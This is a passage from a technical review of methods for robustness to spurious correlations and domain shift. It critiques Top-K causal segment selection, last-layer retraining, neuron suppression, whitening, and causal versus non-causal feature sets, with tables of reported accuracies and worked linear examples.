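Almost all of the gain comes from two domains. Top-3 gains 75.6 points over ERM on inverted digits and 37.4 on thin ones, but only 2.8 on rotated digits and 4.1 on thick ones. It scores below both IRM and CaSN on the rotated and thick digits. The largest gain, on inverted digits, is over an ERM score of 9.79 per cent, which is about what random guessing achieves with ten classes.

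The printed averages contain small errors. The four Top-3 accuracies average 87.88 per cent, and the four Top-4 accuracies average 86.63 per cent. The averages for the three values of K therefore differ by about 1.2 points, rather than the half point in the printed figures. Both differences are small compared with the gap to ERM.

Top-3 loses about 1.9 points of accuracy on the training domains, with the largest loss on noisy digits (from 97.64 to 94.03 per cent). The simplicity argument predicts higher accuracy on new images from these domains too. Cheng and Li do not specify whether the figures come from held-out digits. If they do, the losses are evidence against reduced overfitting as the explanation for the gain.

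The benchmark also lacks a shortcut like the one in Waterbirds. Each transformation applies equally to all ten digits, so blur or noise gives a classifier no information about which digit is shown. The equivalent for birds would be photographing both types against the same backgrounds in training, then changing the backgrounds in the test. A classifier can still learn the bright-pixel cue discussed earlier, which the training domains cannot reveal. To test shortcut removal, one could colour the digits so that colour predicts the label strongly in one training domain, weakly in another, and wrongly in the test domain.

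### Photographs, art, cartoons and sketches

PACS is a more realistic benchmark, with photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Cheng and Li train on two of these domains and test on the other two, which gives six splits. The next table shows the mean accuracy (%) over the two test domains for each split, alongside the best of the six rival methods.

| Training domains | ERM | Best rival | Top-K selection |
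|---|---|---|---|
| Art, cartoon | 86.78 | 92.58 (MMD) | 91.38 |
| Art, photo | 72.33 | 75.56 (CaSN) | 86.87 |
| Art, sketch | 90.71 | 91.42 (CaSN) | 96.39 |
| Cartoon, photo | 83.45 | 86.94 (MMD) | 89.89 |
| Cartoon, sketch | 84.79 | 86.16 (CaSN) | 88.93 |
| Photo, sketch | 83.00 | 85.48 (MMD) | 94.87 |

Top-K selection averages 91.39 per cent accuracy over all six splits, compared with 85.71 for CaSN and 83.51 for ERM. The gain is more evenly spread than on the digits, and no baseline has accuracy close to chance. For example, with art and photographs as training data, accuracy rises from 74.87 to 89.29 per cent on cartoons and from 69.79 to 84.45 on sketches.

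Top-K selection does not perform best on every split, although Cheng and Li say it does in the table's caption. When the training domains are art and cartoons, MMD, which trains a network to produce similar feature distributions in every domain, is 1.2 points ahead. The difference comes from the sketches, where MMD scores 86.24 per cent and Top-K selection 83.35. On photographs both are close to 99 per cent.

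### What the ERM baseline might be

Cheng and Li give one accuracy per method and domain, with no repeated runs or error bars. They do not test randomly chosen segments or report the total number of segments. They call Top-3 the best setting on both benchmarks, but the PACS tables give only one result for their method and do not state K. On the digits, the three values of K give similar accuracy on the training domains, and the evidence for Top-3 is its accuracy on the test domains. They describe no other way of choosing K. If they chose K by test accuracy, the reported Top-3 result is slightly optimistic.

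It is also unclear whether the row labelled "baseline (ERM)" reports the baseline classifier from the paper's own procedure, which uses every segment of the same encoder. If so, the comparison already comes close to isolating the effect of selection, because Top-K selection retrains on the same images that trained the baseline. Keeping all m segments would therefore reproduce the baseline, apart from randomness in training.

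On this reading, accuracy on unseen domains for the digits would have to fall from about 87 per cent with four segments to 58 per cent with all of them, even though adding the third and fourth barely changes the result. That could happen if one or two of the later segments carry a feature that inversion reverses. A plot of accuracy against K up to m would show where the drop occurs.

The row may instead describe an ordinary network trained from pixels to labels. The gap would then combine the effects of selection and the encoder, since Cheng and Li describe training the encoder in controlled settings to reconstruct images rather than classify them. An encoder trained this way might represent inverted digits more usefully even if the classifier kept every segment. In the detailed PACS results, the label is "ERM (Base)", which weakly supports the first reading but does not confirm it.

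### Refitting the last layer

Retraining can produce large gains without any causal score. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), the best-known form of *last-layer retraining*, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They train a network with ERM, discard its last layer and freeze the rest. They then fit a new linear layer on held-out images in which every group, such as waterbirds on land, is equally common. To use more of the held-out data, they fit the layer ten times on different balanced subsets and average the weights.

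Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent on Waterbirds and from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and only about 1 per cent of the training images show blond men. It also rose on two text datasets. Mean accuracy, weighted by how common each group is in training, fell by about 4 points on both image datasets. Sagawa and colleagues' method, which minimises the worst group's loss, gave similar results but needs group labels for the whole training set, rather than only for the held-out images as DFR does.

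The method works because the encoder has often already learned the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this by replacing the backgrounds of the Waterbirds test images with plain grey. One network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8 per cent on the original images to 93.7 per cent on the grey ones. Another network, trained only on birds in front of their typical backgrounds, improved from 38.4 to 94 per cent. Both networks could recognise the birds, but their last layers gave too much weight to the background.

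Neither refitting the last layer nor selecting components can recover features that the encoder never learned. In a further experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues stacked an easy image (a 0 or a 1) on top of a harder one and made the lower image determine the label. In most versions, refitting the last layer recovered the information in the lower image well, in some cases from a network that had scored 0 per cent on its worst group. The exception was a version in which the lower images were cars and trucks and the digit matched the label in every training image.

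Refitting the last layer also changes a network's behaviour less than training the whole network does. When shape and texture conflicted in a picture, a standard network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, classified by shape 21.4 per cent of the time. Refitting its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0 per cent, while training an entire network on those pictures gave 81.4 per cent.

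### Better group balance explains most of the benefit

Later work found that retraining sometimes helps even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data. Retraining would then be useful in itself, and any method that includes it would share the benefit. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to explain this finding in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

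The evidence did not support their first hypothesis, *neural collapse*, in which a network's features for all training images of a class shrink towards a single point. They suspected that the largest groups would dominate that point and bias the last layer, and that refitting on images the network had not seen would remove the bias. But the features had not collapsed even after more than three times the usual amount of training.

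Hill and colleagues then varied the *group ratio*, the size of the minority groups relative to the majority groups, from 0.05 to 1. They set it separately for the original training and the refitting, and kept the amount of data in each stage constant. They also gave the ERM models used for comparison the held-out data, so that refitting would not benefit from having more data.

Refitting clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. When they were less balanced, refitting made that accuracy worse. Across the group ratios, the worst-group accuracy of refitted models also correlated closely with that of ordinary ERM models. The average correlation was about 0.93 on Waterbirds, above 0.99 on CivilComments (a dataset of online comments), and about 0.75 on CelebA, where one of the five coefficients was only 0.35. Each coefficient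 compares accuracies at just five group ratios, so the results from directly varying the balance are stronger evidence than the correlations.

The same pattern appeared on the standard versions of four benchmarks, which do not use artificial ratios. Refitting without rebalancing was either worse than ERM or within one standard deviation of it.

Several methods that seem to work without group labels improve the balance between groups indirectly. *Automatic feature reweighting* gives each held-out image a weight proportional to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the original network assigns to the correct label. With γ = 4, an image with p = 0.2 counts about 20 times as much as one with p = 0.95. Networks tend to do badly on minority groups, so the weights favour those groups. Class-balanced refitting had earlier succeeded on Waterbirds because it used half of the validation set, where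 each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water.

Hill and colleagues note a few exceptions on CelebA and CivilComments, where some combinations of class-balancing methods gave refitted models that beat every ERM model by at least one standard deviation. They suggest that the particular images used for refitting may matter in these cases.

This finding suggests that retraining alone should add little to Cheng and Li's gains with Top-K selection, because they retrain on the same mixture of domains used to train the baseline, which does not improve the balance. Their gains more likely come from selection or the encoder. However, this is an inference from a related setting, since Hill and colleagues studied minority groups rather than unseen domains.

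### Retraining often selects features already

DFR also mixes selection with retraining. Kirichenko and colleagues use an ℓ1 penalty, as lasso does, because the balanced held-out set is small compared with the number of features. The penalty lets the refitted layer drop features it does not need, and they report that this regularisation is important for good performance.

Retraining can involve considerable selection. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to Waterbirds and to photographs of skin lesions. On average, 65 per cent of the last-layer weights were zero for Waterbirds and 96 per cent for the skin images. A user of DFR therefore already has a classifier with few inputs, chosen by how well they predict balanced data, and a causal score would have to improve on that choice.

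The skin images also show the limits of selecting whole neurons. Nearly half of the benign training images, but none of the malignant ones, contained a coloured patch stuck to the skin. Le and colleagues pasted patches into malignant images to complete the test set.

| Test group | ERM (%) | DFR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.29 | 77.72 |
| Benign, patch | 100 | 95.77 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.38 | 85.84 |
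| Malignant, patch | 65.00 | 98.61 |

DFR's reported 21-point gain in worst-group accuracy is measured on the group with the lowest accuracy under ERM. A different group is worst after retraining, so by the usual definition, which takes each model's own worst group, the gain is 13 points, from 64.38 to 77.72 per cent. Average accuracy falls from 90.12 to 87.43 per cent.

Patches still affect the refitted classifier's predictions, raising its accuracy on malignant images by 13 points. This is odd, because accuracy would fall if the classifier simply treated a patch as a sign of a benign lesion. The pasted patches may look different enough from the real ones for a classifier to tell them apart, so this test group is a less reliable guide than the others.

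Le and colleagues found some individual neurons that responded to the lesion, some that responded to the patch, and some that responded to both. One of the mixed neurons responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. DFR had kept neurons like this. Any method that keeps or deletes entire coordinates has the same difficulty with mixed neurons, whatever score it uses. The evidence consists of activation maps for a few example images, and Le and colleagues caution that such maps may be inaccurate.

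### Choosing features from every layer

*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) adds an explicit selection step to DFR. The method collects features from all layers, because a network may discard a useful feature before its last layer. It fits a linear classifier on balanced data, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero. It then scores each feature by the length of its weight vector, keeps a top percentage of the features, and trains a new linear classifier on them.

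This is top-K selection with a correlational score, because it involves no interventions. The results below are means and standard deviations of worst-group accuracy over five runs. HAM10000 is another collection of skin images.

| Dataset | DFR (%) | All layers with selection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 85.99 ± 0.74 | 88.59 ± 0.48 |
| HAM10000 | 67.31 ± 2.61 | 69.69 ± 1.84 |
| Waterbirds | 92.76 ± 0.37 | 90.85 ± 0.45 |

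Selection from all layers helped on CelebA and hurt on Waterbirds. The gain on HAM10000 was smaller than the standard deviation of the DFR runs. Average accuracy across groups changed by about 1 point or less on each dataset.

Even the CelebA result does not isolate the effect of selection, because the new classifier, unlike DFR, can choose among features from earlier layers and uses only some of them. The reported comparison does not include a classifier trained on *all* features from all layers, which would separate the two effects.

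The data used for selection also affected which features were kept. Most came from late layers when the data was balanced, but more came from early layers when it was unbalanced, which Hameed and colleagues attribute to strong spurious features in those early layers. Cheng and Li score their segments with a baseline trained on the original, unbalanced data mixture, so their selection could be skewed in a similar way.

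### Suppressing suspect neurons

NeuronTune, which zeroes suspect neurons before retraining, provides the most informative comparison so far because Zheng and colleagues also retrained without the selection step on the same data. The table shows worst-group accuracy after refitting the last layer on the training data, with each class equally represented.

| Suspect neurons | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) |
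|---|---|---|
| None suppressed | 82.7 | 53.9 |
| Suppressed, identified on validation data | 92.2 | 83.1 |
| Suppressed, identified on training data | 78.0 | 58.5 |

Suppressing the neurons identified with validation data added 9.5 points on Waterbirds and 29.2 on CelebA. It also helped on two text datasets. Refitting alone cannot explain these gains, since the versions with and without suppression were both refit on the same images.

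The last row shows that the results depend heavily on the data used to identify the neurons. When Zheng and colleagues used the training data, the results on Waterbirds and both text datasets were worse than with no suppression. They point out that a network may have memorised its training images and so make few errors on them, and NeuronTune needs errors to identify suspect neurons. The comparison with the first row is not exact, because the version without suppression still had access to the validation data, probably for choosing the final model.

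Validation data also add new information. The Waterbirds validation set is balanced across backgrounds, so errors on it make the shortcut easier to detect. Part of the apparent benefit of selection may therefore come from better balance, of the kind that Hill and colleagues describe. That balance would affect the classifier through the choice of neurons instead of through the refitting data.

A second experiment on CelebA controls for this better. Zheng and colleagues identified the suspect neurons on one half of the validation set and refitted the last layer on the other half. They then multiplied these neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 1. Leaving the neurons unchanged (a factor of 1) gave a worst-group accuracy of 73.0 per cent. Removing them (a factor of 0) raised it to 87.3 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 93.9 to 90.3 per cent. Both versions were refitted on the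 same half, so the 14-point difference comes from removing the neurons.

The intermediate factors had almost no effect. A factor of 0.2 gave 71.5 per cent, slightly less than no suppression. This is expected, because a linear layer that can adjust its weights freely can cancel a factor of 0.2 by making the corresponding weight five times larger, but no weight can restore an activation of zero. The result supports deleting features outright, as Top-K selection does, at least when the refitting has no strong penalty on large weights.

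None of these comparisons suppresses an equal number of random neurons, so they don't show how much the choice of neurons matters. *ShortcutProbe*, by Zheng, Ye and Zhang, offers some indirect evidence from a related method. It looks for shortcuts among directions in the latent space instead of single neurons, searching for features shared by images of different classes that the network gives the same label. It then refits the last layer so that these features alone no longer predict the label.

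On the same half of the validation set, ShortcutProbe reached a worst-group accuracy of 83.4 per cent on CelebA, compared with 72.2 per cent for a version of DFR that balanced classes rather than groups. On Waterbirds the two were almost equal, at 90.8 and 90.3 per cent. ShortcutProbe deletes nothing, but adds a term to the training objective that penalises learned directions. When Zheng and colleagues replaced these directions with random ones in a test on chest X-rays, the results were still better than refitting without the term. Some of the benefit therefore came from the term itself, not from finding the right shortcuts. Top-K selection needs a random control for the same reason.

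### Changing the scale without removing anything

Selection also changes the relative scale of the classifier's inputs, and scale alone can affect which features a linear classifier uses. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) analyses the *max-margin classifier*, which separates the classes perfectly with the smallest possible weights. Logistic regression approaches it on separable data as the penalty on the weights shrinks to zero.

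A feature's scale affects how much the classifier relies on it. Suppose a feature has variance λ and would have weight v if its variance were 1. On the original scale, the same predictions need a weight of v/√λ, which adds v²/λ to the quantity that the classifier minimises. For the same v, a feature with variance 25 therefore adds one twenty-fifth as much as a feature with variance 1. If the background varies more than the bird in the representation, the classifier relies more on the background, even when both predict the label equally well.

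*Whitening* removes this preference by transforming the features so that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. When no feature is redundant, the transformation is invertible, so it discards no information. Holstege and colleagues test it on synthetic data with one core feature, one spurious feature on a scale five times larger, and many noise features. The spurious feature matches the label in 90 per cent of training examples and 50 per cent of test examples.

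They derive the weights that the whitened classifier approaches as the numbers of examples and noise features grow, with more noise features than examples. With a noise level of 0.1 in both informative features, the core feature's weight is about 0.97 and the spurious feature's is about 0.004. After correction for the fivefold difference in scale, the spurious feature has about one forty-fifth of the core feature's influence. In simulations, whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy when there were fewer noise features than examples, and still clearly beat ERM when there were more.

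This method uses no group labels, interventions or deletion. If Top-K selection happens to remove segments with large variance, it could produce a similar benefit even when the score is uninformative. The effect of scale depends on how the last layer is trained, as the CelebA experiment with partial suppression shows, so scale may not have affected Cheng and Li's results. But a test of selection should at least apply the same scaling to every classifier it compares.

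### A comparison that would isolate selection

One would measure what selection contributes by training four classifiers with the same frozen encoder and retraining set but different inputs. The first uses the K components with the highest causal scores. The second uses the K with the highest correlational scores, such as the accuracy of a classifier trained on each component alone. The third uses K random components, and the fourth uses all of them.

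| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| All components against the original classifier | The effect of retraining |
| Random K against all components | The effect of using fewer inputs |
| Correlational K against random K | The benefit of choosing predictive components |
| Causal K against correlational K | The benefit of scoring by intervention |

If the gain comes from using fewer inputs, randomly chosen components should do nearly as well as the causal ones. If the causal and correlational classifiers are equally accurate, they may be using the same components, which is worth checking. If they are, the interventions have added nothing to the much simpler correlational ranking.

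The closest existing comparison of causal and unfiltered choices is *UNMASK* (2026), which studies text and filters the candidate shortcuts that define groups for DFR, not latent components. Dropping the one candidate in ten that failed a causal check changed worst-group accuracy from 70.67 to 71.84 per cent with one language model, which is less than the variation between runs. It brought no benefit with another model.

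With few segments, one can test every possible selection instead of random ones. Eight segments form only 56 sets of three, and training a small classifier on each set takes little compute. One could then rank the causal choice among all 56. A random choice would come first less than 2 per cent of the time.

The whole experiment needs repeating with newly trained encoders, because results vary considerably even for standard methods. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 60.0 per cent for Sagawa and colleagues, 74.9 for Kirichenko and colleagues, and 80.3 in the ShortcutProbe tests. These figures differ by more than the gain from DFR, so a baseline copied from another paper cannot serve as the control.

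Three settings could bias the result unless researchers control them. They should use the same K for all the reduced classifiers and choose it without using the test domains, for instance by holding out one training domain. They should also use the same type of penalty for all four classifiers. An ℓ1 penalty would itself select among the components in the classifier that has all of them, so it belongs in a separate, fifth classifier. Researchers should score the components on the same data in the causal and correlational versions, because NeuronTune's results changed so much with the data used to identify the neurons.

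It would also be useful to run the comparison once with the original training mixture and once with group-balanced data. If causal selection helped only with the original mixture, it would be a substitute for group labels, which is valuable when nobody knows what the shortcut is. If it still helps with balanced data, it removes something that refitting the last layer leaves behind, such as the influence of the patches in the skin images.

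## When does removing non-causal features lower accuracy?

Removing non-causal features can lower accuracy in both familiar and new domains, even when the causal scores are correct and selection keeps exactly the observed causes of the label. A non-causal feature may carry information about unrecorded causes. Even when it adds no information, it can help by changing which weights a classifier learns from a small training set.

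### A redundant feature that improves the fit

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, give an example with two *core features*, z₁ and z₂, which determine the target exactly:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂.

The spurious feature is s = z₁ + a·z₂, where a is a fixed number. Anyone who knows z₁ and z₂ can calculate s, so s gives them no more information about y.

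The training set contains one example, with z = [1, 0], s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit it perfectly. Khani and Liang pick the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is the solution that gradient descent tends to reach in such problems. Without s, the model learns the weights [2, 0], because z₂ is 0 in the only example and gives no reason for a nonzero weight. With s, the model can fit the example more cheaply by giving z₁ and s a weight of 1 each, which lowers the sum of squares from 4 to 2. Its prediction is then

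z₁ + s = z₁ + (z₁ + a·z₂) = 2z₁ + a·z₂,

so it has implicitly learned the weights [2, a].

Both models predict the effect of z₁ correctly. On a new input, the squared error is 4z₂² without s and (2 − a)²z₂² with it, so removing s raises the error whenever a is between 0 and 4. At a = 2, the model with s predicts the effect of z₂ exactly, even though z₂ never varied in training. At a = −1, removing s lowers the squared error from 9z₂² to 4z₂².

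The general result covers linear regression with more features than examples, where the training data determine the weights in only some directions. In the remaining directions, a model without the spurious feature s sets its weights to zero, while a model with s uses a multiple of the spurious feature's own weights. The best multiple depends on the test population. Removing s raises the error exactly when the multiple learned in training has the same sign as the best one and is less than twice its size.

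Removing the same non-causal feature can help one group and hurt another, depending on how the test inputs vary. Suppose y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, the non-causal feature is s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and the model has one training example, in which only z₁ is nonzero. The model with s implicitly learns the coefficients [2, 2, −2] for z₁, z₂ and z₃, and the model without it learns [2, 0, 0]. Removing s therefore hurts a group whose members differ mainly in z₂ and helps one whose members differ mainly in z₃.

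This happens only when data is scarce. Once the examples cover every direction, both models recover the true weights and removing s makes no difference. In Top-K selection, the effect therefore matters most when there are few labelled images or the representation has very many dimensions.

### Balanced data do not settle the question

A common remedy for shortcuts is to balance the data so that the spurious feature no longer predicts the target. Khani and Liang prove that this balance does not determine whether removing the feature helps. In their example, the target is y = z₁ + z₃ and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄. The two training inputs are [1, 0, 0, 0] and [0, 1, 0, 0]. Both have s = 1, but y is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so s does not predict y in the training data. The model without s predicts z₁, and the model with s predicts z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/3.

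The first two test inputs below are theirs. The last two, added here, reverse the result.

| Test input | s | y | Prediction without s | Prediction with s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2, 1, 0] | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/3 |
| [0, 2, 0, 1] | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| [0, −2, 1, −4] | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| [1, 3, −1, 4] | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each pair has the same values of s and y as the training data. Removing s lowers the total squared error on the first pair but makes two perfect predictions wrong on the second. No statistic that uses only s and y can distinguish these situations.

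Removing one shortcut can also increase a model's reliance on a similar one that the selection rule misses. Suppose y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, the spurious features are s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃, and there is again one training example, in which only z₁ is nonzero. A model with both spurious features gives each a weight of ⅔. Deleting s₂ raises the weight on s₁ to 1, which moves the implicit weight on z₂ from −2 to −3, further from its true value of 2.

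### Lipstick, earrings and toxic comments

Khani and Liang tested whether real data behave in the same way. They trained a small network on 1,000 labelled images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to predict whether a person is wearing lipstick. One version also received a yes-or-no input for earrings. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 50 runs.

| Group | Share of images | With earrings input | Without it |
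|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 |
| Everyone | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 |

Removing the input lowered average accuracy by 1 point but raised worst-group accuracy by almost 26 points, so whether removal lowers accuracy depends on which measure is used. The larger model's accuracy fell to 66.7 per cent when Khani and Liang set the earrings input to whichever value was worse for each image. They prove that, in the linear case, removing the feature always reduces this worst-case error.

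The test for toxic comments used 500 labelled examples and treated 17 identity terms, such as "gay", as spurious. Removing the terms lowered average accuracy from 90.1 to 89.0 per cent. Among comments containing "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points on harmless ones and fell by 40 points on toxic ones. Some of that loss probably occurred because removing the terms discarded useful information, since Khani and Liang point out that a remark can be toxic about one group and harmless about another. They also found biased labels, which raise the measured accuracy of a model that uses the terms.

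The interaction between shortcuts also appeared on CelebA, but it was small. Removing hair colour from a model that used both hair colour and earrings lowered accuracy in the earrings-only group from 37.0 to 33.3 per cent.

### Sixteen tasks with real domain shifts

In these experiments, the training and test data came from the same source. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared feature sets across real changes of domain, using 16 classification tasks on tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

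They sorted the features by hand, using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. A *causal* feature almost certainly influences the target, and it is hard to argue that the target influences the feature. The *arguably causal* set adds features that plausibly influence the target but may also be influenced by it. *Anti-causal* features are effects of the target. In the diabetes task, the domains are racial groups. Education and former smoking count as causal. Obesity is only arguably causal, because diabetes treatment can also increase weight, and high blood pressure is anti-causal.

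| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | – |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |

For each feature set, Nastl and Hardt tuned a wide range of models, from boosted trees to methods designed for domain shift, without using the test domains to choose among them. On all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy both in and out of domain, within the margin of error. The arguably causal set also beat the causal set on all 16 tasks.

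Using only causal features generally did not reduce the loss of accuracy when the domain changed. On seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all features. The causal set had a clear advantage only on hospital mortality, where its models were stable because they predicted the more common outcome regardless of their inputs.

Adding anti-causal features to the causal features improved out-of-domain accuracy on all five tasks that had anti-causal features. This was surprising because, on their own, the anti-causal features predicted only about as well as a constant guess in the training domain, and did extremely badly in the new domain on two of the tasks.

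Nastl and Hardt also drew 500 random subsets of the features for each task. Only a few significantly outperformed the full set, all on a task about whether students answer questions correctly. Those subsets all lacked the feature recording which skill the question tested, so the one deletion that helped was of a feature that is almost certainly a cause.

The causal feature sets are much smaller than the full sets, so the study does not show that causal features are worse than an equal number of non-causal ones. But it does compare keeping all the features with keeping only the causal ones, which is the relevant choice for Top-K selection.

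Most of the loss seems to come from removing probable causes. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) reused the same feature groups on a set of these tasks. With boosted trees, average out-of-domain accuracy was 77.0 per cent with all features, 76.7 with the arguably causal set, which leaves out only the clearly non-causal features, and 69.9 with the causal features alone. Three of the five methods tested did slightly better with the arguably causal set than with all features, although these results are averages over random settings, not results from tuned models.

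### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the benchmark does not meet the conditions under which causal features should perform better. They looked at income, public health coverage and voting, the three tasks with the largest gaps. Nastl and Hardt had plotted how much each feature's relationship with the target changed between domains. Many of the largest changes were in features labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task. For many non-causal features, the relationship hardly changed.

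Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels are wrong or unmeasured variables confound the relationships. But the plots treat one feature at a time, and a true cause's link with the target can also change because the other causes are distributed differently in the new domain, even if all of them are in the table.

They then simulated the target as

y = a·x + s·(bᵀr) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal features, and s controls the strength of their link with y. They trained with s = 1. When s stayed at 1 in the test data, the model with all the features won. When s changed to −1, the model with x alone won.

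This can happen even if the link only weakens. If r is independent of x, the noise has variance 1, and bᵀr has mean 0 and variance B, the expected squared error is 1 + (1 − s)²B with all features and 1 + s²B with x alone, so the causal model has the lower expected error when s is below ½. As written, though, the equation makes r an input to y. That makes r look more like a cause with an unstable effect than a non-cause, so the simulation is better evidence about stability than about causation.

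The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt say explicitly that they don't dispute the theory. They question only whether its assumptions hold in typical tabular data, and Machlanski and colleagues argue that those assumptions don't hold.

### How large a shift justifies removal

The theory in question is a worst-case argument, and it explains why both results can be true. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, write robust linear prediction as a minimax problem. One chooses the coefficients b to minimise the largest expected squared error over a set 𝓕 of possible distributions:

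min_b max_{F ∈ 𝓕} E_F[(Y − Xᵀb)²].

If the set of distributions 𝓕 contains only the training distribution, ordinary least squares minimises the worst-case squared error over 𝓕, and it uses every predictive feature. If 𝓕 contains every intervention on the features, however large, the causal coefficients minimise it. On the training distribution, the causal coefficients can do no better than least squares and may do much worse.

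Between these extremes lies a range of compromises. Take the earlier three-variable example, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, with all noise variances equal to 1. Suppose a new domain can shift X₂ by any amount up to V. A predictor with weight c on X₂ and 1 − c on X₁ has a worst-case error of

(1 − c)² + c²(1 + V²),

which is smallest at c = 1/(2 + V²).

| Largest shift V | Best weight on X₂ | Worst error, best weight | Worst error, least squares | Error, X₁ only |
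|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 25.50 | 1 |

Least squares is more accurate than the causal predictor until V reaches about 1.4, and much less accurate after that. The best weight on X₂ shrinks as the possible shifts grow, but it reaches zero only if the shifts have no limit. Deleting X₂ is still reasonable when nobody can bound the shift, because at V = 10 its worst-case error is only 0.01 higher than that of the best compromise. At V = 1, deletion raises the worst-case error by half.

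Anchor regression implements this compromise. An *anchor* is a recorded variable, such as location or experimental batch, that generates differences within the training data. The method splits the prediction error into the part the anchor can predict and the rest, then multiplies the squared size of the first part by a number γ. Setting γ to 1 gives least squares, and larger values protect against larger shifts of the kind the anchor produced. In similar simulations, Nastl and Hardt found that causal features gave the best out-of-domain accuracy only after a strong shift. Their 16 tasks probably lie near the top of the table.

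### When a cause is missing

The worst-case guarantee also assumes that the data include every cause of the target. If one is missing, a non-causal feature can stand in for it. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, analyse the model

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise, X = C₁ − C₂ + noise,

where nobody observes C₁, and C₁, C₂ and both noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. X does not cause Y, but X + C₂ equals C₁ plus noise, so X and C₂ together reveal something about the missing cause. Least squares predicts C₂ alone if it may use only the observed cause, and (3C₂ + X)/2 if it may also use X. The table gives the expected squared errors when one fits both predictors before anything changes.

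| Change in the new domain | C₂ only | C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean of C₁ rises by 2 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Extra noise in C₂ | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Extra noise in X, variance 4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Dropping X helps only in the last row, and only once the extra noise in X has a variance above 2. When the hidden cause changes, X becomes more useful, and the predictor without X, which is supposed to be robust, has the larger loss. Methods that look for invariant features can also fail. If the mean of C₁ varies between training domains, no subset of C₂ and X has a stable relationship with Y, so such a method may return no features. This happened to an invariance-based method in Zuo and Wang's study of bicycle hire, and it ended up predicting a constant.

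Causal features can also be missing from an image. If reeds hide a duck's bill and feet, the encoder cannot represent them, so the water around the bird is useful evidence.

Reddy and colleagues explain Nastl and Hardt's results with hidden variables that influence both the features and the target. For example, a state's economic policy affects both household income and who receives food stamps, so the link between income and food stamps changes when the policy differs between domains. Extra features that carry information about the hidden variable make this link more stable. In synthetic data with this structure, adding such features reduced the prediction error.

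Their evidence that hidden causes affect the real tasks is weaker. They estimate how much the domain reveals about the target once the features are known, and for seven of the eight datasets the estimate is about 2. The targets are yes-or-no labels, so the true value cannot exceed 1 bit and these estimates must be wrong. Hidden causes remain a plausible explanation, but these figures do not support it.

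### When people respond to the classifier

Non-causal features are most likely to shift a lot when someone has a reason to change them. In *strategic classification*, people learn how a classifier decides and change their features to get the result they want. In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) study when an institution facing this behaviour should use only causal features. In their example, a bank predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. Income affects repayment, while education only reflects a hidden factor, such as social background, that also affects repayment.

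Their first theorem gives conditions under which a causal classifier makes no errors. Suppose a borrower repays if x + u ≥ 0, where x is income on some scale and u is a hidden factor equal to −1 or 1. Everyone with x of at least 1 repays, everyone below −1 defaults, and for everyone in between the outcome depends on u. A bank that lends only when x is at least 1 initially turns away some good borrowers. But if applicants can raise their income by up to 2, everyone in the ambiguous range moves up to 1 and repays. Applicants who cannot reach 1 would default, so the bank is right to refuse them. The result still holds if applicants later become willing to make a greater effort.

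A classifier that also rewards education gives applicants another way to qualify. In this model, more education changes the prediction but not repayment, so the bank lends to people who default.

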